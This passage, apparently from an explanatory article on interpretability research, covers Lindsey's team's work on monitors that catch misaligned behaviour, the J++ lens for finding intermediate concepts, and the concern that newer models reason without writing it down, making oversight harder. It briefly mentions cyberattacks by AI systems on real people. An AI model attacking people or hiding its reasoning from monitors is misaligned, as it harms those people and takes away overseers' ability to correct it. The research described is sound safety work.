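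Much of the work Lindsey describes concerns current or past behaviour. The team wants to catch misaligned behaviour in training and deployment and to find the causes of incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and computer systems. A monitor can help without forecasting anything if it detects a warning sign in time for someone to intervene. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment, which requires forecasting how the model will behave in unfamiliar situations.

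Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, a new method that identifies the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably than its predecessors. It could make a variable such as the position of a name easier to find, but researchers would still have to test whether knowing the variable improves forecasts.

Lindsey sees urgency mainly because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the tools improved on what a capable predictor could learn from the conversation. If future conversations reveal less about how a model reached its answer, tools that add nothing now could become useful, as long as they describe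 the model's internals accurately.
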